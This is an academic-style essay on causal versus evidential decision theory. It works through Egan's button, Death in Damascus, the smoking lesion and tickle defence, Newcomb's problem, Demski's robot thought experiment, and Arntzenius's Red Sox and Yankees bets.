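### Egan's button

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan offered several cases as counterexamples to CDT. In the best known, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without psychopaths, unless she is one herself. She is confident that she isn't, but she thinks that only a psychopath would press the button. Pressing it wouldn't make her one.

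Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents*, sets the value of pressing at −90 if she is a psychopath and 10 if she isn't. Not pressing is worth 0 either way. Let r be her probability that she will press. If she is sure that psychopaths press and others don't, r is also her probability that she is a psychopath, so

U(press) = −90r + 10(1 − r) = 10 − 100r

If she starts at r = 1%, pressing is worth 9, and a causal agent who acts on that value will press. Egan thinks pressing is clearly irrational. He argues more generally that it is irrational to choose the option one confidently expects to cause the worse outcome, and that CDT must be wrong if it recommends doing so. An evidential agent won't press, since V(press) is −90 and V(not press) is 0.

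Joyce answers that the calculation at r = 1% leaves out evidence. Since pressing looks better, the agent should become more confident that she will press, and so more confident that she is a psychopath. She can stop revising only at r = 10%, where pressing and not pressing are both worth 0, so CDT no longer favours pressing.

Armendt makes a similar reply to another of Egan's cases. Mary is thinking of shooting her rival, and she knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim. At first she is confident that she won't shoot and that she would hit if she did, so CDT endorses shooting. Once she confidently expects to miss, CDT endorses holding back. Armendt thinks Egan has taken advice that was right for Mary's earlier beliefs and applied it to her later ones.

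Schwarz adds that the starting point is unstable for an agent who knows herself. If pressing were the rational choice and she knew she was rational, she would know she was going to press, and so she couldn't be confident that she wasn't a psychopath. She could have the beliefs Egan describes only if she thought she was irrational.

These replies answer Egan's charge that CDT tells an agent to press the button when she expects pressing to kill her, but they don't show that she should refrain. At r = 10% the two acts tie, so CDT permits pressing, and anyone who shares Egan's intuition will still object. But the intuition may not be independent evidence against CDT. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if cases like Newcomb's problem don't already refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either.

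In the later book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed argues that a causal agent should still regard pressing Egan's button, A, as better than doing nothing. Ahmed infers this from two choices involving a second button, B, which also kills all psychopaths but charges a fee of 1. Pressing B is no evidence that one is a psychopath. If she can only press B or do nothing, she should press B. If she must press either A or B, she should press A, because that saves the fee whether or not she is a psychopath.

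Schwarz replies that the value of pressing A depends on what else the agent could do. When the alternative is B, she becomes sure that she will press A and that she is a psychopath, so A is worth −90 to her and B −91. When the alternative is doing nothing, she ends up 10% confident that she will press A, and pressing it is worth 0. Ahmed's argument would work if her self-prediction were the same in all these choices, but there is no reason for it to be, because her options affect which act she expects to perform.

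### Mixed decisions

A mixed decision assigns a probability to each available act. For example, the man in Damascus might decide to go to Aleppo with probability 50%. Arntzenius hopes mixed decisions will let agents avoid regret. If the man is 50% sure he will go, each city is worth 5 to him. If the mixed decision is worth the average of the two, it is also worth 5, and he has no reason to change his mind.

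Plommer argues that this is the wrong way to value a mixed decision when the prediction tracks the act that results. He compares it to a bet about pets. An animal shelter is sending you two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are equally likely to be both cats or both dogs. A $100 bet at even odds that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a bet that he is a dog. But if you must bet on "dog" when Tom is a cat and on "cat" when Tom is a dog, you will lose $100 every time, even though the average value of the two bets is zero, because the fact that determines which bet you make also determines that it loses.

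The same thing happens in the Damascus case if the book is 90% reliable about where the man ends up. However he mixes, he survives only 10% of the time, so the mixed decision is worth 1. When he has settled on going to Aleppo with probability p, his causal values for the two pure acts are 9 − 8p for Aleppo and 1 + 8p for Damascus. Both are above 1 if p is strictly between 0% and 100%. At p = 50%, for example, going straight to either city is worth 5, so he would rather do that than carry out the mixed decision. So no mixed decision is ratifiable, and neither pure act is ratifiable. In his slides, Joyce similarly finds that no randomized act is ratifiable in a case with a brain lesion, unless special assumptions are made.

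Averaging does work if the predictor can foresee only the probabilities the man has chosen, not where he ends up. The 50–50 decision is then worth 5 and is ratifiable. A coin whose outcome Death couldn't foresee would make averaging work, but it would also let the man survive half the time. Plommer argues that this would spoil a story about how nobody can cheat Death. Such a coin also conflicts with the assumption that the book is right 90% of the time about each act, however he comes to perform it.

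The same argument applies to the button case. If the agent pressed the button because of an internal lottery unconnected with her mental health, pressing wouldn't be evidence that she was a psychopath, which contradicts the case's description. If pressing is still evidence of this, a decision to press with probability 10% is worth 0.1 × (−90), or −9, while the pure acts of pressing and not pressing are both worth 0 at that self-prediction.

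Plommer nevertheless thinks Arntzenius is right about the probabilities an agent should have at the end of her deliberation. Joyce's argument for these probabilities doesn't assume that a mixed decision is ratifiable. But an agent who has these probabilities hasn't yet acted.

### From probabilities to acts

To compare the agents' long-run results, we need to know what they do. This is easy to work out if the man in Damascus simply acts on his initial self-prediction. He goes to Aleppo when p is below 50% and stays when it is above 50%. But this means he always does what he thought less likely. If he starts every round with p at 20%, he goes to Aleppo every time, and his self-prediction is badly mistaken.

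Arntzenius's theory doesn't select an act. He tentatively suggests that making a mixed decision is just having certain probabilities for one's acts at the end of rational deliberation. Decision theory then evaluates those probabilities rather than the acts themselves, which he admits is odd. On this theory, the man should be 50% confident that he will go to Aleppo, but that doesn't determine how often he goes. If we also assume that his self-prediction is accurate, he goes half the time.

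The frequencies follow more directly on Schwarz's view. A rational agent in the button case remains undecided, 90% inclined to do nothing and 10% inclined to press, and a chance process below the level of conscious reasoning selects the act. She controls how strongly she is inclined towards each act, but has only probabilistic control over what her body does. Over many rounds, she presses about one time in ten.

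Ahmed objects that an agent who is indifferent between two acts, yet 90% confident that she will perform one of them, seems to have given up her agency. Schwarz compares her to Buridan's ass, the donkey between two equally good stacks of hay. It can settle on one stack and be confident that it will eat from it, while still finding both equally good. The comparison is limited, because the donkey's confidence doesn't make the other stack look better, whereas in the button case not pressing looks better if the agent's confidence that she will press rises above 10%. Schwarz also allows that she may have "reduced agency" in such cases.

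Armendt and Joyce treat the equilibrium as a tie, which the agent may break either way. Joyce also permits mixed acts, but Plommer rejects them because they are worth less than the pure acts. On any of these views, the man may stay in Damascus. But if he always breaks the tie that way, an accurate self-prediction would give Aleppo a probability of 0%, not 50%, and at 0% the acts don't tie. To be both in equilibrium and right about himself, he must choose Aleppo in half of such cases.

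He also has to carry out whatever he picks. Suppose he picks Aleppo and starts saddling his camel. If he then becomes 60% confident that he will go, Aleppo is worth 4.2 and Damascus 5.8, so he wants to stop. Plommer sees two ways the agent might still get to Aleppo. His self-prediction might stay at 50% until it is too late to turn back, which is hard to believe of someone who can see what he is doing. Or he might complete the journey even though he now thinks it is the worse option, but it is unclear why a causal agent would do that. Plommer leaves the problem unsolved.

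In Death in Damascus, the agent's average return doesn't depend on how he breaks the tie. He survives one time in ten in either city, even though each act looks worth 5 in equilibrium. In the button case, how the agent breaks the tie does affect her average return. If pressing is as strong a sign of psychopathy as she thinks, she averages 0 if she never presses and −9 if she presses one time in ten. Anyone who compares her returns with an evidential agent's therefore has to specify how often she presses.

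## Working out an evidential agent's choice when she knows her own motives

An evidential agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem because her act is evidence about the prediction, but the act may stop being evidence once she knows the motives inclining her towards it.

### The smoking lesion

In the standard example, a lesion causes lung cancer and separately makes people more likely to smoke, but smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. Suppose that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. Susan enjoys smoking, which is worth 10 to her, while cancer is worth −100.

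By CDT she should smoke, since smoking is worth 10 more whether or not she has the lesion. What EDT advises depends on how often smokers have the lesion. Here are some invented figures for 1,000 people:

| | Smoke, lesion | Smoke, no lesion | Abstain, lesion | Abstain, no lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel a craving | 360 | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| Feel no craving | 10 | 40 | 90 | 360 |

Of the 500 smokers, 370 have the lesion (74%), compared with 130 of the 500 abstainers (26%). If Susan knows only this,

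V(smoke) = 10 − 74 = −64

V(abstain) = −26

so EDT advises her to abstain. Almost everyone thinks this is bad advice, as Schwarz says in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, because abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer.

Ellery Eells defended EDT in the early 1980s with an argument now called the tickle defence. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving (the "tickle"), and Susan can feel whether she has one. If she does, only the top row of the table applies to her. In that row, 80% of both smokers (360 of 450) and abstainers (40 of 50) have the lesion, so once she knows about her craving, smoking is no further evidence that she has it. Now V(smoke) is −70 and V(abstain) is −80, so smoking is the better choice under EDT.

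Let T be what the agent knows of her motives. T screens off her act A from the circumstance K if the act gives no further evidence about K once she knows T:

P(K|A,T) = P(K|T)

Her evidential value for A is then

Σ P(K|A,T) u(A,K) = Σ P(K|T) u(A,K)

The right-hand side is the causal value of A for someone who knows T. So if the condition holds for every act and circumstance, EDT and CDT agree.

### Eells's assumptions

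Eells argued that even without a craving, a rational agent always has a full description of her own beliefs and desires, which plays the same role as a craving. Later writers call this description a "metatickle". Eells assumed that a common cause can make a rational person perform an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best.

Khan (2023) explains how the condition follows in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. If the lesion works only through beliefs and desires, then among people with the same beliefs and desires, those with the lesion smoke as often as those without it. In the top row of the table, for example, both groups smoke 90% of the time. Independence is symmetrical, so among these people, smokers also have the lesion as often as abstainers. Smoking is linked to cancer only through the lesion, so it gives no further evidence about cancer either.

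One way to resist the argument is to suppose, as Bas van Fraassen suggested, that the lesion might instead affect whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies that Susan is then really choosing whether to try to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the lesion. Schwarz accepts this reply but doubts that a rational agent must know her desires. EDT requires her to choose the act that is best by her actual beliefs and desires, and she could do that reliably without knowing what they are.

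Ahmed also suggests that she would discover her desire by deliberating, because becoming confident that she will smoke would reveal it. Schwarz answers that she would discover it too late. Smoking would still be bad news while she is only fairly confident that she will smoke, and by the time she is certain, she has already made up her mind and V(abstain) is undefined.

Schwarz describes a version of the case in which EDT still advises abstaining. People with the lesion want to smoke so badly that they would accept cancer for it, while everyone else has at most a weak desire. Susan doesn't have the lesion, but she can't tell how strong her desire is. Suppose smoking is worth 150 to people with the lesion and 10 to Susan. If they all follow EDT, people with the lesion smoke, since 150 − 100 is more than 0. Smoking then proves that someone has the lesion and abstaining proves that they don't,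 so Susan compares 10 − 100 = −90 with 0 and abstains. She gives up 10 and gains nothing in return, although her conditional probabilities are all correct.

### How much self-knowledge Newcomb's problem requires

In Newcomb's problem, let r1 be the probability of the million given one-boxing and r2 its probability given two-boxing, both once T is known. Then

V(one-box) − V(two-box) = $1,000,000 × (r1 − r2) − $1,000

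EDT therefore one-boxes exactly when r1 − r2 exceeds 0.001. Without T this gap is 0.8, so self-knowledge has to reduce it by more than 99.8% before EDT favours two-boxing. In Susan's case the gap starts at 0.48 and the threshold is 10/100, or 0.1, so a reduction of four-fifths is enough to change EDT's recommendation.

A small blind spot in the agent's self-knowledge can therefore change what EDT recommends. Suppose the predictor usually bases his prediction on motives the agent knows about, but in a fraction h of rounds he bases it on something in her that she can't detect, and in those rounds he predicts each act correctly 90% of the time. Given T, the gap is then 0.8h, so EDT one-boxes if h is greater than 1/800.

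The threshold is the sure gain from two-boxing divided by the large prize. In a version by Schwarz, these amounts are $10 and $1,000, so the threshold is 0.01. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) notes more generally that if the stakes are high enough, a predictor need not be much better than random to create a problem like Newcomb's.

José Luis Bermúdez argues that in realistic cases EDT agrees with CDT, because the agent can obtain all the readily available information about the prediction before she chooses. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of the book containing this argument, Gallow connects it to Eells's defence. With Newcomb's payoffs, however, the two theories agree only if the agent has nearly all the information the prediction was based on, not just what is readily available.

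It is also unclear what she could learn from her motives. One-boxers and two-boxers can want money equally and agree about how reliable the predictor is. They may differ only in the decision rule they follow, and a common cause could affect their choices through that rule. Eells set this possibility aside by supposing that the agent believes her training and genetic make-up influence how rational she is far more than the common cause does. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) objects that a lesion could affect whether someone smokes by affecting which decision theory she uses. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor would have every reason to look at the agent's decision theory.

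Even if she knows that she follows EDT, each act is evidence about what EDT recommends, and so about the forecast, until she has worked out the recommendation. For her acts to stop being evidence about the forecast, it seems she would have to know the result of her deliberation while she was still deliberating.

### Huttegger's reconciliation

Huttegger thinks Eells never properly explained how an agent comes to know her metatickle, and tries to show how she could learn it by deliberating. He starts from Skyrms's model of gradual deliberation, but has the agent compare acts by their evidential values.

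Skyrms had used the model against Eells. He let r1 − r2 shrink to zero as the agent became certain of either act, reasoning that someone who knows what she will do has little left to learn from doing it. Suppose this gap is 3.2q(1 − q), where q is her probability of one-boxing. At q = 50% the gap is 0.8, so one-boxing looks much better and q rises. The gap then shrinks until it reaches 0.001 at about q = 99.97%, where the two acts look equally good. If q went any higher, two-boxing would look better and q would fall again. She therefore stays almost sure that she will one-box but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She ends up certain of two-boxing only if she starts more than 99.97% sure of it.

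Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule for revising q but changes the assumption about the gap between r1 and r2. In his model, r1 and r2 move towards each other as the agent deliberates, however confident she is about her act, and they stay equal once they meet. He argues that she shouldn't stop deliberating just because her options are tied, since if her act is still evidence about the box, there is still something about herself that she hasn't taken into account.

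Suppose each step of deliberation halves the gap.

| Step | r1 | r2 | r1 − r2 | V(one-box) − V(two-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | $799,000 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | $399,000 |
| 5 | 0.5125 | 0.4875 | 0.025 | $24,000 |
| 9 | 0.5008 | 0.4992 | 0.0016 | $563 |
| 10 | 0.5004 | 0.4996 | 0.0008 | −$219 |

For nine steps she leans further towards one-boxing. At the tenth she starts moving towards two-boxing, and if she continues she becomes certain that she will two-box. An agent who had to choose after nine steps would probably one-box. Huttegger notes that when the gap doesn't close completely, the result depends on how fast it shrinks compared with how fast she revises q.

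The table ends with the probability of the million at about 50%, which is too high for someone sure to two-box, since only 10% of two-boxers find the million. Huttegger says the 50% comes from assuming that r1 and r2 always add up to 1. He also gives a model without that assumption, in which she can end up certain that she will two-box and that the opaque box is empty.

The argument depends most on the assumption that deliberation eventually uncovers everything the agent's act could reveal. Huttegger accepts that it sometimes won't. She may think the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions, and he sees nothing obviously irrational in that. But then she believes that something other than her beliefs, her desires and the rule she accepts is influencing her choice. In Huttegger's terms, she doesn't see herself as acting with "integrity", and he claims to reconcile evidential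 and causal decision theory only for agents who do.

Lewis had already granted that a fully rational agent can't face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. He objected that decision theory should also guide partly rational agents, who may not know how strong their own desires are. Huttegger replies that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories. That is a fair aim, but average wealth depends on what agents actually choose, which depends on how much self-knowledge they have. Evidential agents who can't introspect one-box and average $900,000. If Huttegger's fully informed agents two-box and the predictor still foresees this 90% of the time, they average $101,000, the same as causal agents. The argument from wealth then can't rely on the premise that EDT's followers are richer.

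The reconciliation also doesn't extend to every problem. Khan applies Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus with a journey that costs 1. With a 90% reliable appointment book, the probability that Aleppo is in the book starts at 0.9 if the man goes there and 0.1 if he stays. If these two probabilities move towards each other at the same speed, they meet at 0.5. Staying is then worth 5 and going 4, so the evidential man becomes certain that he will stay. The causal man of the previous section reaches equilibrium about 44% confident that he will go, with Aleppo's probability at 0.45 and both acts worth 4.5. Both men now regard their acts as independent of the book, but they assign different probabilities to its contents. Khan shows that the men could still end up with the same probabilities, but only if deliberation took a very particular route.

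### Robots that don't know what they want

Demski raises a different problem with the smoking lesion case in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. The case assumes that people with the lesion smoke more often, but if they all follow EDT and EDT requires abstaining, none of them smoke. Demski repairs the case by using robots that don't know their own utility functions.

Each robot has one module that holds its beliefs and another that uses its utility function to calculate the value of each act. The belief module has no access to the utility function or the calculation, so the robot can learn what it wants only from what it does. This rules out the tickle defence.

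Half the robots love smoking and half don't. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers and destroys all of them, whether they smoke or not. The robots know this, but they can't see the list.

| | Smokes, destroyed | Smokes, survives | Abstains, destroyed | Abstains, survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to a smoke-lover | −90 | 10 | −100 | 0 |
| Utility to other robots | −101 | −1 | −100 | 0 |

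A causal smoke-lover smokes, because smoking is worth 10 more whether or not the hunter comes. An evidential smoke-lover considers what smoking would indicate. If smoke-lovers always smoked and other robots almost never did, smoking would indicate near-certain destruction, so the robot would abstain. If smoke-lovers smoked no more often than other robots, smoking would not be evidence of destruction, so the robot would smoke.

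Demski also gives every robot a small chance of smoking at random. In equilibrium, evidential smoke-lovers smoke slightly more often than that. A commenter on the post calculated that, with equal numbers of each type, they smoke at about one and a half times the random rate. If other robots smoke 1% of the time, smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5% of the time. About 60% of the robots that smoke are then smoke-lovers, compared with about 50% of those that abstain, so smoking (10 − 60) and abstaining are both worth −50.

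The hunter destroys every smoke-lover of either kind, but the causal ones do better, averaging about −90 while the evidential ones average almost −100. A defender of EDT can't say that the hunter gave the causal robots a better opportunity. The evidential robots also have accurate beliefs, since they correctly predict that they will almost never smoke and have the right frequencies for each type. They do worse because they are avoiding evidence about a desire that their calculations already use.

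Another commenter on the post reversed the result by changing the payoffs. In this version, a smoke-lover gets 10 from smoking if the hunter is going to destroy it, −90 from smoking if he isn't, and 0 from abstaining. Other robots always lose 100 by smoking, so they never smoke. An evidential smoke-lover smokes, because it reasons that only smoke-lovers smoke, so if it smokes, the hunter will come and it will get 10. A causal smoke-lover that thinks it is 50% likely to be a smoke-lover values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and abstains. It would smoke only if it were more than 90% sure that it was a smoke-lover.

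The commenter blames how these robots calculate. A smoke-loving robot considers the possibility that it isn't a smoke-lover, but still values the outcome as a smoke-lover would. Someone else replied that the causal robot is right to abstain, given the information it has. On either view, ignorance of one's desires doesn't consistently favour EDT or CDT.

### Using facts the agent doesn't know

Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, argue that real agents are always somewhat unsure of their own degrees of belief, their utilities and the acts open to them. This uncertainty can lead them to take bets they are bound to lose. Jane is 50% confident of rain, but she thinks there is only a 50% chance that her confidence is exactly 50%. She is offered a bet that wins $2 if her confidence in rain isn't 50% and loses $1 if it is. The bet looks worth 50 cents to her, so she takes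 it. But her confidence is in fact 50%, so she loses, as would anyone with her beliefs who took the bet.

Isaacs and Levinstein propose "self-confident" versions of both theories. These evaluate acts using the probabilities the agent would have if she took her actual beliefs, utilities and available acts as given, even though she doesn't know what they are. Under self-confident EDT, Jane refuses the bet. In Demski's robot example, a smoke-lover using this theory calculates as if it knew it was a smoke-lover. It therefore treats the hunter's arrival as certain, so smoking is worth −90 and not smoking is worth −100. With the commenter's payoffs, smoking is worth 10 and not smoking is worth 0. Self-confident CDT gives the same advice in both cases.

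In effect, these theories put T into the calculation without requiring the agent to know it. The obvious objection is that she can't use advice based on facts she doesn't know. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that a self-confident agent might bet her life for a nickel while expecting to lose. They reply that standard theories have the same problem, since someone who doesn't know her degree of belief in rain can't tell which bets on rain those theories recommend. An agent can also sometimes work out the advice by considering each possibility. In their version of the smoking case, Susan knows that she likes smoking but not which brand she prefers, or which preference goes with the cancer-causing condition. Whichever answers are taken as given, smoking is no further evidence of cancer, so self-confident EDT recommends that she smoke.

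This doesn't settle Newcomb's problem. If one-boxers and two-boxers have the same beliefs, utilities and options, taking those as given doesn't change r1 or r2. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore expect the dispute to continue between the self-confident versions of EDT and CDT.

### What a problem has to state about introspection

EDT's advice depends on what the predictor or the common cause responds to, which could be a craving, a belief, the agent's decision theory, or a tendency to slip when carrying out a decision. It also depends on which of these she can detect by the time she must act, since Huttegger's agent gives different answers after nine steps and after ten. If she doesn't know her own utilities, we must also specify whether her calculation still takes them as given.

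The conditional probabilities should then be the ones she has after taking all this into account. A predictor's record with the general public isn't enough to determine them, just as the 74% and 26% in the smoking case weren't enough once Susan had noticed her craving. EDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem only if, among agents who know as much about themselves as she does, the percentage of one-boxers who find the million is still more than a tenth of a point higher than the percentage of two-boxers who do. The usual 0.9 and 0.1 easily meet this condition if they are her probabilities after introspection.

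## Choosing which cases to average over: the Red Sox and Yankees bets

Once we know what each agent believes and does, we still have to decide which cases to include in her average. In Newcomb's problem, that decision determines who comes out ahead. If the predictor foresees each act 90% of the time, the averages are:

| Rounds included | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | $900,000 | $101,000 |
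| Rounds with the million in the box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Rounds with an empty box | $0 | $1,000 |

One-boxers do far better over all rounds, but two-boxers do $1,000 better in each of the smaller groups. This is possible because one-boxers find the million in 90% of their rounds and two-boxers in only 10% of theirs. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

### Unequal opportunities

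Causalists think the two lower rows give the fair comparison, because one-boxers had better opportunities before they chose. A one-boxer usually chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while a two-boxer usually chooses between nothing and $1,000. Wells traces this defence to Gibbard and Harper.

For Bluecomb, his case of the blue-eyed one-boxer, Wells invents an "insane theory" that advises one-boxing and a "sane theory" that advises two-boxing. If blue-eyed people tend to follow the insane theory, its followers are richer on average, but nobody would conclude that its advice is rational.

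Wells thinks that wealth is sometimes relevant. In a case he calls Coin Toss, a fair coin determines whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. Agents can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Those who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and those who pay lose $2,000. Both groups get the cheque half the time, so the gap reflects how well they chose. Paying leaves agents $3,000 worse off whether we count only the rounds with the cheque, only those with the invoice, or all of them.

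Gibbard and Harper also argued from transparent boxes, and Chloe uses their argument in Gallow's dialogue. Fred sees a million in the left box and takes only that box. Erica and Chloe each see an empty left box and leave with $1,000. Erica agrees that Fred made a mistake by leaving $1,000 behind, even though he ended up richer than her. But Fred had different evidence, so she doesn't count his choice as the same as hers, and she still thinks it fair to compare her winnings with Chloe's when the box is opaque.

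Ahmed takes a similar view in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. According to Schwarz, Ahmed grants that two-boxing is better whatever is in the box, but says that this "looks beside the point". He thinks causalists simply have an intuition that an agent should consider what would happen if she acted otherwise. In repeated trials of Newcomb's problem, people who consider this end up poorer, and he thinks this evidence should outweigh the intuition.

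Schwarz answers that evidentialists rely on an intuition too, and give up a guaranteed $1,000 because of it. He accepts that an agent should decide to ignore what would happen if she acted otherwise, if she could make that decision before the prediction. But in Newcomb's problem she chooses only after the predictor has filled the box or left it empty.

### Counting the wealth a choice creates

Erica presses Chloe to say how she does think rational choice is connected to money. Chloe first proposes comparing the two acts over the same long run. If the million is in the box 10% of the time, as it is for two-boxers, two-boxing averages $101,000 and one-boxing $100,000.

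This proposal fails in a game with two doors. A predictor puts $100 behind the door he thinks the agent won't choose, and he is right 80% of the time. Agents who choose the black door average $20, but would have averaged $80 by choosing the white door over the same run. The same is true with the colours swapped, so both choices fail Chloe's test. Erica also objects that the comparison is unfair, because choosing white throughout a black-chooser's run would make the predictor wrong 80% of the time, while the game stipulates that he is right 80% of the time.

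Chloe then lets each agent keep her own long run, but counts only the wealth that her choice creates. For a choice between A and B, the loss from choosing A is

U(B | A) − U(A | A)

where U(B | A) is, as before, the causal value of B for someone who has decided on A. A negative loss means that choosing A created wealth. Chloe's rule is to choose the act with the lower loss.

Gallow tests the rule on another game, in which the agent may take only one of two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. The predictor, who is right 90% of the time, puts $100 in envelope X if he expects the agent to take Y, and otherwise leaves X empty.

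| Game | Choice | Average return | Average from the other choice, same run | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-box | $900,000 | $901,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's problem | Two-box | $101,000 | $100,000 | −$1,000 |
| Doors | Either door | $20 | $80 | $60 |
| Envelopes | X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Envelopes | Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

Chloe's rule now recommends two-boxing and permits either door. In the envelope game it recommends X, even though people who take X end up with half as much as people who take Y. Chloe accepts this result. She points out that we don't judge an investor by the size of his fortune if he inherited most of it, and she thinks one-boxers were likewise given their millions by the predictor.

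Erica suggests measuring how much each person's fortune grows during the game. Chloe replies with a version in which the predictor pays the million, if there is one, into the agent's bank account the day before she chooses. A one-boxer's fortune then doesn't grow during the game, because she turns down the $1,000. Both think this version is the same as the original in every relevant respect, so this growth can't be the right measure.

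Erica still claims credit for her millions. She agrees that leaving the $1,000 behind didn't put the million in the box, but she thinks it is enough that her choice was evidence the million was there. This repeats the original disagreement. Chloe measures the wealth a choice creates by comparing it with what the other act would have brought, and Ahmed thinks that comparison is irrelevant.

### Which rounds pose the same choice?

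Schwarz illustrates the problem with a dinner for decision theorists. Guests who have defended CDT choose from a five-star menu, while guests who have defended EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT defenders eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT because the two groups had different options. Comparing agents' winnings is relevant only if they faced the same choice, and decision theorists disagree about what counts as the same choice.

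- Ahmed groups rounds by what the agent knows when she chooses. All rounds of Newcomb's problem then pose the same choice, and one-boxers do better.
- Schwarz holds fixed every relevant fact outside the agent's control, including the contents of the opaque box. Two-boxers then do better.
- Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defended in 2017, recommends taking only one box even when both are transparent. Its supporters treat seeing a full box and seeing an empty one as the same type of situation. By that standard their agents do best, because they usually see a million in the box.

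Ahmed notes that two-boxers do better if the contents of the box stay fixed through infinitely many repetitions, but argues that nobody can justify averaging over those cases without begging the question. Schwarz agrees, and adds that Ahmed can't justify his own grouping either. He concludes that arguments from which agents end up richer always beg the question.

"Always" seems too strong. In Coin Toss, taking the box for free does better on average whether we group rounds by what the agent knows or by what is in the box. But EDT and CDT give the same advice there. To argue against either theory from wealth without begging the question, one would need a case where the theories disagree but the same option does better under every reasonable grouping.

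### Arntzenius's bets

Arntzenius tried to turn the taunt against evidentialists in *No Regrets*. The Red Sox and the Yankees play a long series of games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. Before each game, the agent must place one of two bets:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | $2 |

Before she bets, a perfect predictor of both her bets and the games tells her whether she will win her bet, but not which team will win.

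Suppose he says that she will win. If she bets on the Yankees, they will win and she will get $1. If she bets on the Red Sox, they will win and she will get $2. So after this message

V(Yankees) = $1 and V(Red Sox) = $2

If he says that she will lose, she loses $2 by betting on the Yankees and $1 by betting on the Red Sox:

V(Yankees) = −$2 and V(Red Sox) = −$1

An evidential agent therefore bets on the Red Sox after either message. Since they win only 10% of the games, her average return is

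0.1 × $2 + 0.9 × (−$1) = −$0.70

For a causal agent, the circumstances are the two possible results of the game, which her bet doesn't affect. Winning or losing the bet can't be a circumstance, because that depends partly on which team she backs. If the message doesn't change her 90% confidence in the Yankees, then

U(Yankees) = 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × (−$2) = $0.70

U(Red Sox) = 0.9 × (−$1) + 0.1 × $2 = −$0.70

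The causal agent bets on the Yankees every time and gains an average of 70 cents a game. On these figures, causal agents average $1.40 a game more than evidential agents, and everyone could have foreseen this difference.

### The wrong population of acts

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, raise two objections. One is that Arntzenius averages over an inappropriate population of acts. Suppose one agent bets on the Yankees in 100 games and another bets on the Red Sox in the same games.

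| | Games with the message "win" | Games with the message "lose" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees bettor | 90 games at $1 | 10 games at −$2 | $70 |
| Red Sox bettor | 10 games at $2 | 90 games at −$1 | −$70 |

Within each message, the Red Sox bettor makes $1 more per game. She does worse overall because she hears "lose" nine times as often.

Wells explains why this undermines Arntzenius's argument. Before the message, the agent expects Red Sox bets to do worse, but EDT doesn't advise them then. If she had to bet at that point, V would be 70 cents for the Yankees and −70 cents for the Red Sox, so she would choose the Yankees. After the message, EDT advises betting on the Red Sox, but by then she expects that bet to do better, and it does among people who have heard the same message. Arntzenius's argument combines the advice EDT gives after the message with the average she expected before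 it.

An evidentialist can accept this without changing her view of Newcomb's problem. She averages over rounds in which the agent has the same information, so she separates games by message but doesn't separate Newcomb rounds by the hidden contents of the box. The rule is consistent, but Schwarz questions Ahmed's reason for it. Ahmed says an outcome counts as foreseeably better only if it is better on the evidence the agent has when she chooses. Schwarz objects that this is EDT's own standard, so the argument from wealth no longer supports EDT independently.

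A causalist who wants to hold fixed everything outside the agent's control has a different difficulty. The result of the game and the message are both outside her control by the time she chooses, so the causalist should compare only games in which both are the same. But in games where the Yankees win and the predictor said "lose", every bet was on the Red Sox, because the predictor is perfect, so there are no Yankees bets to compare them with. Each of the other three groups also contains bets on only one team, so the causalist has to ask what a different bet would have earned, which we can't learn from the winnings.

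### Whether the case is coherent

Ahmed and Price also argue that the example is subtly incoherent. They rely on Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe in retrocausality, in which causes come after their effects. In *Bringing About the Past* (1964), Dummett discusses a chief who dances so that the young men of his tribe will have been brave, although the time for bravery is over. It is hard for the chief to keep believing that his dancing has this effect if he can find out before he dances whether the men were brave. If he learned that they had been cowards and then danced anyway, the link between his dancing and their bravery would fail.

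The bettor also learns something before she acts, and this restricts what a perfect predictor can tell her. She might respond to his messages in four ways, and for each one we can check which message would come true.

| Bet after "win" | Bet after "lose" | True message if the Yankees win | True message if the Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees | Yankees | "Win" | "Lose" |
| Red Sox | Red Sox | "Lose" | "Win" |
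| Yankees | Red Sox | Either | Neither |
| Red Sox | Yankees | Neither | Either |

If she bets on the Yankees after "win" and on the Red Sox after "lose", the predictor can't make a true prediction when the Red Sox are going to win. Her bet would lose if he said "win" and win if he said "lose". So if he always gives a message and the Red Sox win one game in ten, he is wrong in at least one game in ten. With the opposite betting pattern, he is wrong in the nine games out of ten that the Yankees win.

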